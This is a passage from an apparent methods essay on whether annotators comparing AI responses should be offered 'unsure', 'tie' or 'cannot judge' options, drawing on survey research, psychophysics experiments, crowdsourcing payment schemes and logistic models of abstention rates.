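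A year later, Meta dropped the word "unsure" from the lowest grade. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists it as "marginally better", so an annotator with no view had to report a marginal preference. Meta reduced the effect of these forced answers by training only on the two strongest grades. The *AlpacaFarm* team told its annotators to choose "slightly better" when the difference was marginal, and about 18% of answers were in that category. The team then counted them like any other preference, so a preference based on a comma could count as much as one based on a factual error.

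The best-documented argument for leaving out a neutral option comes from NVIDIA's *HELPSTEER2-PREFERENCE* (2025). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave annotators six graded choices and "Neither response is valid", which was meant for pairs so bad that choosing one would be pointless. They left out "equally good" to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look closely at small differences. The annotators had already rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and 45.5% of pairs with identical ratings still showed an overall preference for one response.

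The rest of those pairs ended in a tie, although no annotator could enter one. Wang and colleagues collected three to five answers per pair, averaged the three most similar ones and rounded the result to a whole number. If two annotators slightly prefer the first response (−1 each) and one slightly prefers the second (+1), the average is −0.33, which rounds to 0. Across the dataset, 22% of pairs ended at 0, and the team excluded them from training. Averaging made ties possible, but it required several answers per pair. It is also impossible to tell from a 0 alone whether the annotators saw no difference or disagreed about which response was better.

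Researchers still use scales both with and without a neutral option. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) uses four grades and no neutral option to compare screen designs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how AI models should use stored information about a user, uses five grades, with "about the same" in the middle. When ten of its participants repeated their judgements three days later, they favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The slight preferences were so inconsistent that the team used only the "much better" answers to test models. The sample is small, but it suggests that a neutral midpoint does not by itself make the answers next to it reliable.

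Strength of preference is also a poor substitute for confidence. One annotator may be certain that A is slightly better, while another suspects that A is far better because B seems to recommend a dangerous dose. A confidence rating beside the choice records this difference. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) includes such a rating for the question of whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge, with levels such as "absolutely sure", "moderately sure" and "I'm not sure".

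Annotation software can detect some hesitation without asking annotators to report it. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, recorded how often annotators changed their top choice among several summaries before submitting it. The number of changes was related to how well annotators agreed with each other, so it may help identify hard decisions, though it doesn't show what made them hard.

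### Separate answers for separate criteria

Trade-offs are easier to recognise if annotators compare responses on one criterion at a time. In *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025), professionals compared pairs of slide presentations on content, coherence and design, with a "similar quality" option for each. This separates a trade-off, where one presentation wins on content and the other on design, from a tie, where all three answers are "similar quality". With a single overall question, annotators could have abstained in both cases.

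The extra questions take time and attention. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project in which participants compared images of public spaces on six criteria, using sliders with a neutral zero. Showing all six at once tired them, so the team showed three at random for each pair and required an answer on at least one. Participants could then leave a criterion blank when they couldn't judge it, which is different from choosing zero. The blanks are still ambiguous because a tired participant can leave them too. Response sets would show that several verdicts are defensible, but not which qualities support each verdict.

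### "Cannot judge", skips and flags

The information from a skip button is easily lost when skips are reported together with other answers. Wang and colleagues let annotators skip tasks they could not rate effectively. Fewer than 10% of items had fewer than three usable answers, which they attribute to skips and "Neither response is valid" answers. That figure combines cases where annotators couldn't assess a pair with cases where they assessed it and rejected both responses.

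*URDUMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses a more informative system, though the project doesn't involve preferences. It is a test of language models built from multiple-choice questions in Urdu, many of them from school examinations without answer keys. Two annotators answered each of these questions and were allowed to look things up. Under the guidelines, they were to choose "unsure / skip" instead of guessing if they had not resolved the answer after about a minute of searching, if two or more options still looked equally plausible, or if the question needed specialist knowledge that they couldn't quickly acquire.

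Annotators could also flag a question, whether or not they answered it, and had to add a short note. The guidelines gave five grounds for a flag:

- more than one option is correct
- no option is correct
- the question is ambiguous or underspecified
- the question refers to a missing picture or chart
- the question is out of scope

An annotator might know the intended answer and still see that a second option is defensible. If the only other choice is an "unsure" button, they have to either give up their answer or leave the flaw in the question unreported.

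The team removed 1,247 of 17,565 questions because of flags and another 243 because someone was unsure. The second number understates how often annotators were unsure, because the team counted questions that were both flagged and marked unsure only as flagged. In one of the team's examples, an annotator gave both marks to a physics question that had lost its superscripts.

The flags translate fairly well to preference data. Annotators could flag that both responses are good, that both are bad, that the prompt is ambiguous, that an attachment is missing, or that the project does not cover the request. The guidelines would also need a flag for cases where the standard itself is unclear. Tabassum and colleagues had no reason to ask about this, because exam questions have correct answers.

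### Paying for an honest abstention

Annotators will use these options honestly only if honesty doesn't cost them money. Shah and Zhou point out that people who earn a fixed amount per completed task tend to attempt questions they are unsure about. They propose a bonus that depends on a few "gold" questions, which are hidden among the others and whose answers the employer already knows.

The bonus starts at a set amount. For each gold question, a skip leaves it unchanged, a right answer multiplies it by 1/T, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. T is the confidence above which the employer wants people to answer. With T = 1/2, a right answer doubles the bonus, which explains the name "double or nothing".

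With T = 2/3, each right answer multiplies the bonus by 1.5. If there are three gold questions and the maximum bonus is 81 cents, the starting amount is 81 × (2/3)³ = 24 cents. One right answer and two skips yield 36 cents, two right answers and one skip yield 54, and three right answers yield 81, but any wrong answer reduces the bonus to zero.

A worker with confidence p in an answer can expect it to multiply the bonus by

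p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T

while a skip multiplies it by 1. At 80% confidence the factor is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so answering pays. At 60% it is 0.9, so skipping pays. The two are equal at p = 2/3, which is T. The size of the bonus so far makes no difference to this comparison.

An additive rule can set the same threshold, for example by paying 27 cents for a right answer, 18 for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. But it pays 54 cents to someone who skips all three questions, compared with 24 under the multiplying rule, and an average of 40.5 cents to someone who clicks at random on questions with two options, compared with about 10. Shah and Zhou prove that the multiplying rule is the only one that makes honesty the most profitable policy and also pays the minimum to a worker whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. The rule is severe, since one wrong gold answer cancels the whole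 bonus. The threshold also assumes that people maximise their average pay, and a cautious person will skip even when well over two thirds confident.

The scheme doesn't transfer directly to preferences, because T is a probability of being right and many preferences have no right answer. A team could treat the majority's choice as correct, but that would reward annotators for predicting the majority. Someone who sincerely prefers the less popular response would do better to vote against their own view or skip. Using pairs with an obvious winner as gold questions would catch people who don't read, but it wouldn't show whether annotators are honest about close pairs. The rule also treats every abstention as a failure to answer, although "tie" is the correct judgement for two identical responses.

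Paying for abstentions uses up money that could have bought answers. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, worked out when the exchange is worthwhile for yes/no questions with a correct answer. In their model every response costs the same, including "unsure", and the majority decides. Let μ be the workers' average accuracy. Suppose that with the option only workers whose accuracy is at least T give an answer, and that they make up a share η of the workforce. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the number of responses that suffices for a reliable majority grows with

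1/(2μ − 1)² without the option, and 1/(η(2T − 1)²) with it

If average accuracy is 60%, the first expression equals 25. If 30% of workers reach 80% accuracy, the second expression is about 9, and the option saves money. If only 10% reach it, the second is about 28, and the team pays for too many abstentions. The saving also depends on workers knowing how good they are, since they decide when to abstain. For preference data, the calculation omits a benefit: the team can learn something about the item or the guidelines from an abstention.

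Penalties and quotas remove that benefit. Suppose an annotator can't separate 20 of the 100 pairs in a batch, and the project allows at most five abstentions. At least 15 guesses will enter the data as preferences. The reported abstention rate will be 5%, as it would be if the annotator had been stuck on 10 pairs or 40. A minimum quota would instead produce abstentions on pairs that people could judge.

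A speed target can also create pressure. Tabassum and colleagues set a pace of 15 to 30 seconds per question, but one of their grounds for answering "unsure" required about a minute of searching, so an annotator who followed that rule spent two to four times as long on an abstention as on an ordinary answer. The guidelines put accuracy ahead of speed, which should have reduced the conflict.

Gooding and colleagues avoided the problem by paying their six in-house annotators a daily rate regardless of output. A project that pays per item can at least pay the same for every answer, including abstentions. It can also include a few pairs with an obvious winner to discourage lazy abstaining. To discourage guessing, it can add a few pairs where abstaining is correct, such as two identical responses or two answers to a question about a file that nobody can open.

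### A specimen form

The following illustrative form, which is untested, asks annotators to judge which of two responses is more helpful. It has four graded choices, from "A much better" to "B much better", and two buttons set apart from them, "No winner" and "I can't judge this". After every answer, the annotator clicks one reason from a short list.

| Answer | One-click reasons |
|---|---|
| A or B is better | More accurate; more complete; clearer; safer; just an impression |
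| No winner | Same quality; difference too small to matter; each is better in a different way |
| I can't judge this | I don't know the subject; something is missing; the instructions don't cover this; it would take too long to check |

Raters can tick a separate box, "Neither response is acceptable", with any answer, so they can reject both responses and still record a preference between them. They can flag broken items in the same way. On this form, the Canberra pair is marked "No winner, same quality", and the Sydney pair gets the same answer plus the tick. The recipes go under "each is better in a different way", the ibuprofen pair under "I don't know the subject", and the resignation letters under "the instructions don't cover this".

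Annotators have to give a reason whether they pick a winner or abstain. If only abstentions required the extra click, choosing at random would be the quickest way to finish the form. Asking for a reason is practical, since *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes a study in which participants answered a multiple-choice question about their reasons when they compared two responses.

Low effort is the hardest reason to collect, because few people will admit to it. The option "It would take too long to check" gives them an acceptable way to say something close to it, provided that choosing it doesn't affect their pay. The software should also record the time spent on each pair. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* kept only votes from users who had spent between one and ten minutes on the websites they were comparing. A fixed minimum would suit this form less well, because people can see within seconds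 that two one-word answers are the same.

The list of reasons should start with an "other" box during a pilot, and the team can turn common entries into buttons. The slide-presentation project developed its list similarly, by analysing common faults in automatically generated presentations. The list still records doubt only when annotators notice it. Someone who wrongly believes they understand the ibuprofen question will choose a winner and click "more accurate".

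## Whether offering the option improves the answers

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer "don't know" as an option. Supporters expect people without an opinion to choose it instead of giving empty answers. Critics expect it to tempt people who have an opinion, or could form one, to avoid the work of answering. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick called this second behaviour "satisficing", which means giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out one's real view.

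Both sides predict that more people will abstain when they can, so a rise in abstentions doesn't settle the matter. They disagree about the remaining answers. If an "unsure" option removes guesses, those answers should be more stable, and people should feel surer of them. If it only lets people avoid thinking, there will be fewer answers, but their quality will be the same.

### The case against the option

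Krosnick, Holbrook, Berent and colleagues (2002) provide the most influential evidence against offering the option in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*. They analysed nine experiments in three household surveys conducted face to face or by telephone around 1990. "No opinion" most strongly attracted people with the least education, people who answered secretly instead of aloud, people who had reached the later questions, and people who put little effort into the survey.

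The last two findings favour satisficing most clearly. Respondents may be tired by late in an interview, but a question doesn't become more obscure because it comes late. The other two findings fit either explanation. Less educated people may find the mental work harder, as Krosnick and colleagues suppose, or they may have fewer opinions on the topics that surveys cover. Answering in secret makes it easier both to be lazy and to admit ignorance.

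Krosnick and colleagues then tested the quality of the answers in two ways. First, they checked whether people answered consistently over time. If leaving out "no opinion" led people to guess, those who had to answer should have contradicted themselves more often when asked again. Second, they checked whether answers responded to a change in the question. For example, support for a policy should fall if the question names a higher price, but guesses would not depend on the price. Leaving out the option did not lower quality on either test. The researchers concluded that offering "no opinion" may not improve the data and may lose some meaningful opinions.

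Many survey organisations followed this advice. In 2004, Adam Berinsky documented that people also say "don't know" on controversial issues, such as racial integration, to avoid giving an answer that others would disapprove of. Annotators who judge responses about race or religion could use an "unsure" button in the same way.

### The 2024 reassessment

Elkjær and Wlezien tested the advice again in an online experiment (*Estimating public opinion from surveys*, *Political Science Research and Methods*, 2024). They recruited 4,810 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and asked them whether they supported or opposed each of eight policies. A random half saw a "don't know" option, and everyone was told beforehand that they could skip questions. After each answer, respondents rated how sure they were of it, and at the end they took a five-question test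 of political knowledge.

Respondents skipped 10 of 19,240 questions (0.05%) when the option was not shown, and declined to answer 2,868 times (15%) when it was. With the option, the rate was 38.5% for the estate tax, 20% for a capital gains tax cut, and between about 6% and 13% for the other issues. Permission to skip therefore did not have the same effect as a visible option, which matters for annotation projects that only mention skipping in their instructions.

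One respondent answered "don't know" to a question about the estate tax and later got the same question without that option. The respondent wrote to Elkjær and Wlezien that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

People who were offered the option and still answered were surer of their answers than people who weren't offered it, by 0.2 standard deviations on average. The difference was 0.07 for the minimum wage and 0.6 for the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien treat this as evidence against satisficing, since they see no reason why people who abstain out of laziness would have been less sure of their answers. But people with a weak preference may be both less sure of it and less willing to work it out. The result shows that the option filters out unsure answers, which may still contain some information.

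Offering an "unsure" option hardly changed the overall balance of opinion. Among people who took a side, it shifted opinion away from an even split by one percentage point on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The largest shift on a single issue was three points, for vaccine mandates (p = 0.04). With eight issues, the chance of at least one result that significant is a little over one in four even if the option has no effect.

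The effects were larger among the 18% of respondents who answered at most one knowledge question correctly. They split almost evenly over keeping the estate tax when forced to choose, but when offered the option, 39% of those who answered wanted to keep it, a difference of ten points. The option moved this group's answers by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 on infrastructure, but on three of the eight issues their answers did not shift in the predicted direction. Well-informed respondents' answers barely changed on the issues where the less informed group's did.

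#### How many forced answers were guesses?

Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" answered at random when they had to choose. The others had a preference that the option would have lost. The estimate rests on a simple model. Let m be the support for a policy among people who answer when they could abstain, d the share who would abstain, and r the share of those abstainers who guess when forced. If the non-guessers among them have the same opinions as everyone else, forced support is

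m − d × r × (m − 1/2)

On average, m was about 68% and d was 15%, and forcing people to answer lowered support by about one percentage point. So r is roughly 0.01/(0.15 × 0.18), or about 37%.

The estimate is very sensitive to that one-point shift. If the true shift were zero, it would imply that nobody guessed, and if it were two points, that about 74% did. The model can also fail on a single issue. On the estate tax, 56% of the least informed respondents would have abstained. Even if all of them had guessed, support for keeping the tax would have risen from 39% to about 45%, but it rose to nearly 50%. The difference could be due to chance, or the would-be abstainers may have leaned towards keeping the tax, perhaps because that sounded like the safer answer.

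The estimates by level of knowledge are the most useful for designing an annotation form. Among the least informed, 22.5% would have abstained, and 73% of those would otherwise have guessed. Per 100 answers, the option therefore removes about 16 guesses and loses about six real preferences. Among the best informed, 10.7% would have abstained, and only 4% of those would otherwise have guessed, so the option removes less than one guess and loses about ten real preferences.

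#### Why the two studies differ

The older surveys used interviewers, and people could volunteer a "don't know" even if nobody offered it. Elkjær and Wlezien note that the median rate of such answers was about 4% in a large collection of mainly telephone polls, against 0.05% in their own forced group. Forced choice is therefore stricter on a screen than in an interview, and it probably collects more guesses.

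The studies also measured different things. Krosnick and colleagues looked at consistency, which a small number of guesses doesn't change much. Suppose 15% of people would abstain if they could, and 37% of those guess when forced to answer. If guessers repeat their answer half the time and everyone else does so 80% of the time, forcing an answer lowers the overall repeat rate from 80% to 78.3%. A survey would need roughly 9,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that drop. The finding that consistency didn't fall rules out widespread guessing but is compatible with the numbers from 2024.

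Finally, in the reassessment, the option had its largest effects on abstention and confidence for technical questions about tax, which many people know little about. Elkjær and Wlezien accept that satisficing occurs. They advise leaving the option out on familiar issues, where it mostly reduces the number of answers, and considering it on obscure ones.

Other evidence suggests that many abstentions are sincere. *Dismissing “Don’t Know” Responses to Perceived Risk Survey Items* (2022), a review of research on how people judge risks, concludes that "don't know" probably reflects limited knowledge and that disallowing it may make results less valid.

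#### Does the option save time?

If people use "don't know" as a shortcut, they should finish sooner when it is offered. Van de Maat (2019), in *Public opinion without opinions?*, tested this on 5,728 members of a Dutch internet panel in 2012. Each member answered 14 opinion questions in one of four versions.

| How the survey offered "don't know" | Average share of non-answers | Average total time |
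|---|---|---|
| In the question and as an answer option | 16% | 196 seconds |
| As an answer option only | 14% | 186 seconds |
| No visible option, but skipping allowed | 1% | 183 seconds |
| No way to decline | 0% | 181 seconds |

People with the option took no less time than people without it, so van de Maat infers that they did not use it to save effort. That is reasonable for the group as a whole, but an average could hide a few people who clicked quickly. The extra ten seconds in the first version don't show deeper thought, because they come to 0.7 seconds per question and people had extra words to read.

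Van de Maat also found that the distribution of opinions was nearly the same in all four versions. When asked whether the United Nations has too little power, over a third of people who saw a "don't know" option used it, far more than on most items. But opinion on that question was evenly divided, and random guesses would not change an even split, so the lack of change there is little evidence of whether the forced group was guessing.

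### Counting dots

Opinion questions have no correct answers, so these surveys could not show whether people who abstained would have been right. Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, used a task that does have correct answers. They showed 254 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, two images filled with dots and asked which had more. One image always had 300 dots, and the other had between 302 and 340. Each worker judged 40 pairs with a "not sure" option and 40 without it, in random order. When the option was missing, undecided workers had to guess.

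The images stayed on screen for five seconds, and workers then had three seconds to answer. Both versions contained ten very easy pairs, with about 450 dots against 300, to catch people who weren't looking. The team excluded 19 workers who got at least three of these wrong or skipped at least five questions, and analysed the other 235.

The team counted each "not sure" as half correct and half wrong, then fitted a smooth curve to the share of correct answers at each level of difficulty. When workers had the option, the measure of misfit between the curve and the data fell from 37.0 to 23.3. The rank correlation between the share of correct answers and the true number of dots rose from 0.83 to 0.87. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy rose with every increase in the number of dots.

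Chance could easily have produced both of the results that Jenadeleh and colleagues take as improvements. They describe the gain in correlation as a medium effect (0.79) and the gain in fit as a large one (0.98), but they calculated these effect sizes from 1,000 random resamples of their participants. The spread among such resamples measures sampling error, so both gains are less than one standard error.

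The change in workload was also small. The median rating for mental demand fell from 77.5 to 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, which was statistically significant. The team measured five other kinds of workload and found no significant difference in any of them. The median for overall workload was 57.5 in both versions.

The two formats also gave different estimates of how well workers could tell which image had more dots, and this result is firmer. The team calculated how many extra dots the fuller image needed for workers to be right 75% of the time. The estimate was 25.2 with forced choice and 27.1 with the "unsure" option, a gap of more than two standard errors.

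#### People who can't tell rarely say so

The team's counts of right, wrong and "not sure" answers are more informative than the fitted curves. The table shows these counts as rounded percentages for five of the 20 difficulty levels.

| Dots in the fuller image | Correct when forced | Correct with the option | "Not sure" | Wrong with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | 55% | 45% | 14% | 41% |
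| 310 | 66% | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| 320 | 72% | 65% | 10% | 26% |
| 330 | 82% | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| 340 | 86% | 81% | 6% | 13% |

When one image had 302 dots and the other had 300, workers who had to choose were right only 55% of the time, so hardly anyone could see the difference. But when workers could answer "not sure", only 14% did, and 41% picked the wrong image.

The number of wrong answers gives a rough estimate of how often people guessed instead of answering "not sure". If people who can't tell pick at random, half of their picks are wrong, so there are about twice as many guesses as wrong answers. On the hardest pair, that makes 380 guesses out of 464 answers, and another 64 answers were "not sure". About 96% of the answers therefore came from people who couldn't tell, but only one in seven of those answers was "not sure". On the easiest pair, a third of the answers came from people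 who couldn't tell, and about one in five of those was "not sure".

So people are ignorant of the answer far more often than they abstain. Between the hardest and easiest pairs, wrong answers fell by two thirds and abstentions by a little over half. A preference dataset with 10% abstentions could contain several times as many guesses as abstentions.

#### What the abstentions replaced

Because the same people worked in both formats, the totals also indicate roughly how they would have answered if forced. Across all 20 levels, workers said "not sure" 931 times, and they gave 328 fewer wrong answers and 603 fewer right ones than in the forced version. Random guessing would have made the two drops about equal, but the abstentions seem to have replaced answers that would have been right about 65% of the time. The figure is approximate, since the dot patterns differed between the formats and chance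 affects both totals, but it suggests that many of these workers knew a little more than they thought.

This could also explain the shift from 25.2 to 27.1 dots. Counting an abstention as half right gives people 50% credit for answers that would have been right 65% of the time, so they look less perceptive than they are. Christiano and colleagues treated ties the same way, giving each video clip half a vote. If annotators who call a pair a tie would tend to pick the better response if forced to choose, the half-vote rule makes the gap between the responses look smaller than it is.

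Leaving out the abstentions doesn't help much either. The remaining answers were 72.5% correct, compared with 71.7% in the forced version. Ding and Zhou used a formula for majority votes in which the value of a set of answers grows with the number of answers times (2μ − 1)², where μ is their accuracy. The forced answers come out about 3% ahead by this formula, because the slightly higher accuracy in the version with abstentions did not quite make up for the smaller number of answers in this task.

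### Is being undecided a separate state?

The dot results are relevant to an old argument in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Gustav Fechner, who founded the field in the nineteenth century, let his participants give undecided answers and counted half of those answers toward each alternative. About a hundred years later, researchers largely abandoned the practice under the influence of signal detection theory.

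According to that theory, each comparison leaves a noisy impression on a line that runs from "clearly left" to "clearly right". The observer has one boundary on the line and answers according to which side the impression falls on. Every impression leans one way, however slightly, and an observer can be sincerely wrong without ever guessing. Asking the observer to choose recovers information that a "not sure" answer would lose.

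García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) defend a different account in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*. Their model has two boundaries, and an observer whose impression falls between them is undecided. When forced to answer, the observer guesses, possibly with a habit of favouring one side. Forced answers mix this habit with what the observer saw, and no analysis of those answers alone can fully separate the two. Offering an "undecided" option should solve the problem because the observer no longer has to guess.

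*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* fitted both models to 19 sets of judgements that showed a bias in how people decided. On a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, signal detection scored better than the indecision model in 18 sets and better than a simpler version of that model in all 19. The participants chose between two answers, though, so the test shows which model better explains forced choices, not how people use an "undecided" button.

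Most experiments that offered an "unsure" option have been small or favourable to it. Christian Kaernbach (2001) asked six people to detect a faint tone in noise and found that the option made the measurements slightly more efficient and no less reliable. According to Jenadeleh and colleagues, Jerry Punch and colleagues (2001) found that people comparing hearing aids gave more repeatable answers when they could say they were not sure. That experiment is unusually close to preference annotation because the participants chose what they liked rather than what was correct.

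If annotators behave as signal detection theory describes, "unsure" means that a preference is weaker than some personal cut-off. Two annotators with the same impression may then answer differently because one needs more evidence before committing. If the indecision model is right, "unsure" means that the annotator has no preference, and a forced answer reflects only chance and habit. The 65% figure from the dots fits the first account better, but preferences between texts may work differently. For example, an annotator who doesn't know which drug dose is safe may have no impression to go on.

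### Trials with annotators

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) treat the dispute as settled in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They asked 480 people whether images of handwritten-style digits showed each digit from 0 to 9, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as the answers. They used the results as soft labels, which are training labels that spread probability over several answers instead of naming one. They explain the design by saying that an "unsure" option "does not encourage satisficing", but they didn't test this, because all their annotators had the option.

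Their source, *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), makes the point more cautiously, calling the results preliminary and relying on two studies. In one, annotators identifying relations between things named in a text could mark their labels as uncertain. They did so more often in some genres, and a language model struggled with the same genres. This suggests that the marks were informative, but it doesn't show what the annotators would have done without the option.

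The other study, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), is a randomised trial. In it, 1,007 people from Prolific each labelled 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither, according to the slides *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022). The team tested three ways of asking the question, each with and without a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose "don't know", and the overall distribution of labels did not change.

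Annotators did not abandon the task for an easy answer, which is reassuring, but this doesn't show that the option improves labels. An option that fewer than 3% use cannot change the overall distribution much, whether they use it out of laziness or honesty. A low rate also doesn't prove that the annotators worked hard. Someone who wants to finish quickly can click "neither" 20 times, and has no reason to prefer "don't know" unless it is faster or safer than the other answers.

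The low rate may also depend on the task, since most people probably feel able to say whether a tweet is offensive. In the digit study, an average of 14% of annotators were unsure about at least one digit for ordinary handwriting, and 42% for images a model generated to be ambiguous.

Other features of the form can matter more than a "don't know" option. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course taught by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter in May 2026, describes a later experiment in which the share of tweets labeled as offensive language ranged from 52% to 59% across five layouts. Models trained on each layout's labels differed by two to three points in accuracy. The course lists survey principles that have held up in tests, such as putting definitions on the screen, but includes no newer trial of "don't know".

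No published experiment appears to have randomly given some annotators an abstention option while they compared AI responses. The advice to offer one in preference annotation is therefore based on surveys, perception tasks and a trial with hate speech.

### From respondents to paid annotators

The finding that overall opinion barely moves is less reassuring for AI developers than for pollsters. A pollster wants the percentage of people who support a policy, so guesses matter little if they leave that percentage almost unchanged. But a reward model learns from individual pairs, many of which have only one or a few labels, so a wrong guess on a pair doesn't cancel out within that pair.

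The differences by level of knowledge probably carry over better. An annotator without medical training who compares two answers about drug doses is much like a respondent who knows little about the estate tax. A doctor rating the same pair is more like the well-informed respondents, whose abstentions mostly hid real preferences. This suggests offering "I can't judge this" to generalists on specialised topics, and asking experts for a slight preference before accepting an abstention. This suggestion is extrapolated from political questions, and general political knowledge is only loosely comparable to expertise in a subject.

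Annotators are likely to be more tempted to skip work than these participants were. The Dutch respondents spent about 13 seconds on each question and the dot counters had at most eight seconds, so abstaining could save them only a few seconds. An annotator with two long reports to compare could save several minutes. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out that surveys ask varied questions and then end, while annotators judge many similar items and often continue until they choose to stop. If tired people abstain more, as Krosnick and colleagues found, the option may do more harm in the third hour of a session than in a short online experiment.

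In a 2025 dissertation on annotation, Beck notes that a fixed fee per task encourages people to rush, while hourly pay encourages them to take longer than they need. Several studies he reviews found that higher pay attracts more work without necessarily making it better. Reputation may matter too. The dot counters could take part only if at least 95% of their previous jobs had been approved. Workers who depend on such a score may worry that "not sure" looks like a failure to do the task, which could be one reason so few of the dot counters used it.

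Annotators also learn which answers make more work for them. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe survey respondents who learn that "yes" leads to follow-up questions and start answering "no". This supports asking for a reason after every answer, as the specimen form does. Eckman and her co-authors also suggest reminding people who often choose "don't know" that the task is important, but the reminder could also discourage someone who is honestly unsure from saying so.

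A developer could test most of this within an ordinary project by giving the abstention options to a random half of the annotators and having both halves judge some pairs in which one response contains a planted error. Comparing the halves would show whether the options reduce wrong choices on those pairs, how many right choices they prevent, and whether people abstain more as a session goes on. The project could also ask annotators to choose anyway after a random tenth of their abstentions. If those choices favour the response without the planted error well over half the time, the annotators had some information that their abstentions did not record.

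## Measuring abstention for each item, annotator and criterion

A project can use its records to calculate an abstention rate, the share of answers that are abstentions, for each item, annotator and criterion. An item's rate is based on all answers to that item, an annotator's on all of that person's answers, and a criterion's on all answers given under that criterion. If five people compare two recipes and two abstain, that item's rate is 40%.

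The denominator of an abstention rate should include every recorded answer, abstentions among them, and exclude items the annotator never saw. If the form separates "tie" from "cannot judge", each should have its own rate. A team also has to choose whether to pool all answers, which describes the dataset, or average the annotators' rates, which describes the annotators. Suppose one annotator abstains on 45 of 900 items (5%) and another on 45 of 100 (45%). The pooled rate is 9%, but the average of the two annotators' rates is 25%.

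### Why an item's raw rate misleads

Annotators differ widely in how readily they abstain. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked AI models' answers to medical questions as "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". The guidelines reserved "abstain" for physicians who lacked the expertise to judge. On the hardest group of questions, the median physician abstained on 13.7% of answers, but the middle half of the physicians ranged from 7.5% to 41.3%.

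Most of the questions had two physician raters. If the two decide independently, the chance that at least one abstains on a given answer is about 14% when each abstains 7.5% of the time, and about 66% when each abstains 41.3% of the time. So the same item could look clear or troublesome depending on which physicians rated it.

A rough correction compares the number of abstentions on an item with the number expected from its annotators' usual rates. For example, five annotators who usually abstain on 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 40% of items should together average 0.7 abstentions per item, so two abstentions on one item are 1.3 more than expected. If all five usually abstained on 40% of items, two abstentions would be the expected number.

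The weakness of this correction is that an annotator's usual rate depends on the items they received. Someone who gets the hardest pairs will look hesitant, and correcting for this will hide how hard the pairs are. The physicians' rates have the same problem, because they rated different questions apart from a shared core of 200.

### A model with three terms

The solution is to estimate the effects of items, annotators and criteria together. Let P be the probability that a particular annotator abstains on a particular item under a particular criterion. A simple model is

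log(P / (1 − P)) = item term + annotator term + criterion term

The left side is the log-odds of abstaining, which is 0 when P is 50%, negative when P is lower and positive when P is higher. The logistic function, which the Bradley–Terry model also uses, turns the sum back into a probability. Any sum of log-odds corresponds to a valid probability, whereas adding percentages could give totals above 100%.

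Suppose an item has a term of −2, a cautious annotator has 1.5, and a vague criterion has 1. Typical annotators and criteria have terms of 0.

| Who judges the item, and how | Sum of terms | Chance of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Typical annotator, typical criterion | −2 | 12% |
| Typical annotator, vague criterion | −1 | 27% |
| Cautious annotator, typical criterion | −0.5 | 38% |
| Cautious annotator, vague criterion | 0.5 | 62% |

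The item's corrected rate is 12%, which is the model's prediction for a typical annotator and a typical criterion. It would still be 12% if all the annotators who judged the item had been cautious and 38% of them had abstained.

The zero points are arbitrary, because adding 1 to every item term and subtracting 1 from every annotator term would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A team can choose them by setting the average annotator term and the average criterion term to zero.

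The model is adapted from the many-facet Rasch model, which psychologists use to score exams when some examiners are stricter than others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the many-facet Rasch model to ratings OpenAI had collected from fifteen people, who scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Some raters were consistently lenient and others strict, and adjusting for this changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries.

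Those ratings were scores, but the same approach works for a yes/no outcome such as abstaining. For example, *Mixing mixed-mode designs in a national health interview survey* used a logistic model with a separate term for each respondent to study which questions people left blank.

AI judges can be measured on the same scale as people. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) did this for ratings of hate speech. It fixed the terms for comments and survey questions at values estimated from human ratings, then estimated how strict each of nine AI models was. A team could similarly fix the item and criterion terms for abstention and estimate only how readily an AI judge abstains.

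The simple model assumes that a cautious annotator is equally cautious about everything, but a lawyer and a doctor with the same overall abstention rate may abstain on different items. An extra term for each combination of annotator and subject would capture this, but would require estimating many more numbers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried adding a term for the system that wrote each summary, but could not determine its value from the data. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, also found that adding more kinds of trait tended to make estimates of item and annotator traits less reliable. It makes sense to start with the three basic terms and add others only if the predictions are clearly wrong.

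### Which annotators must share items

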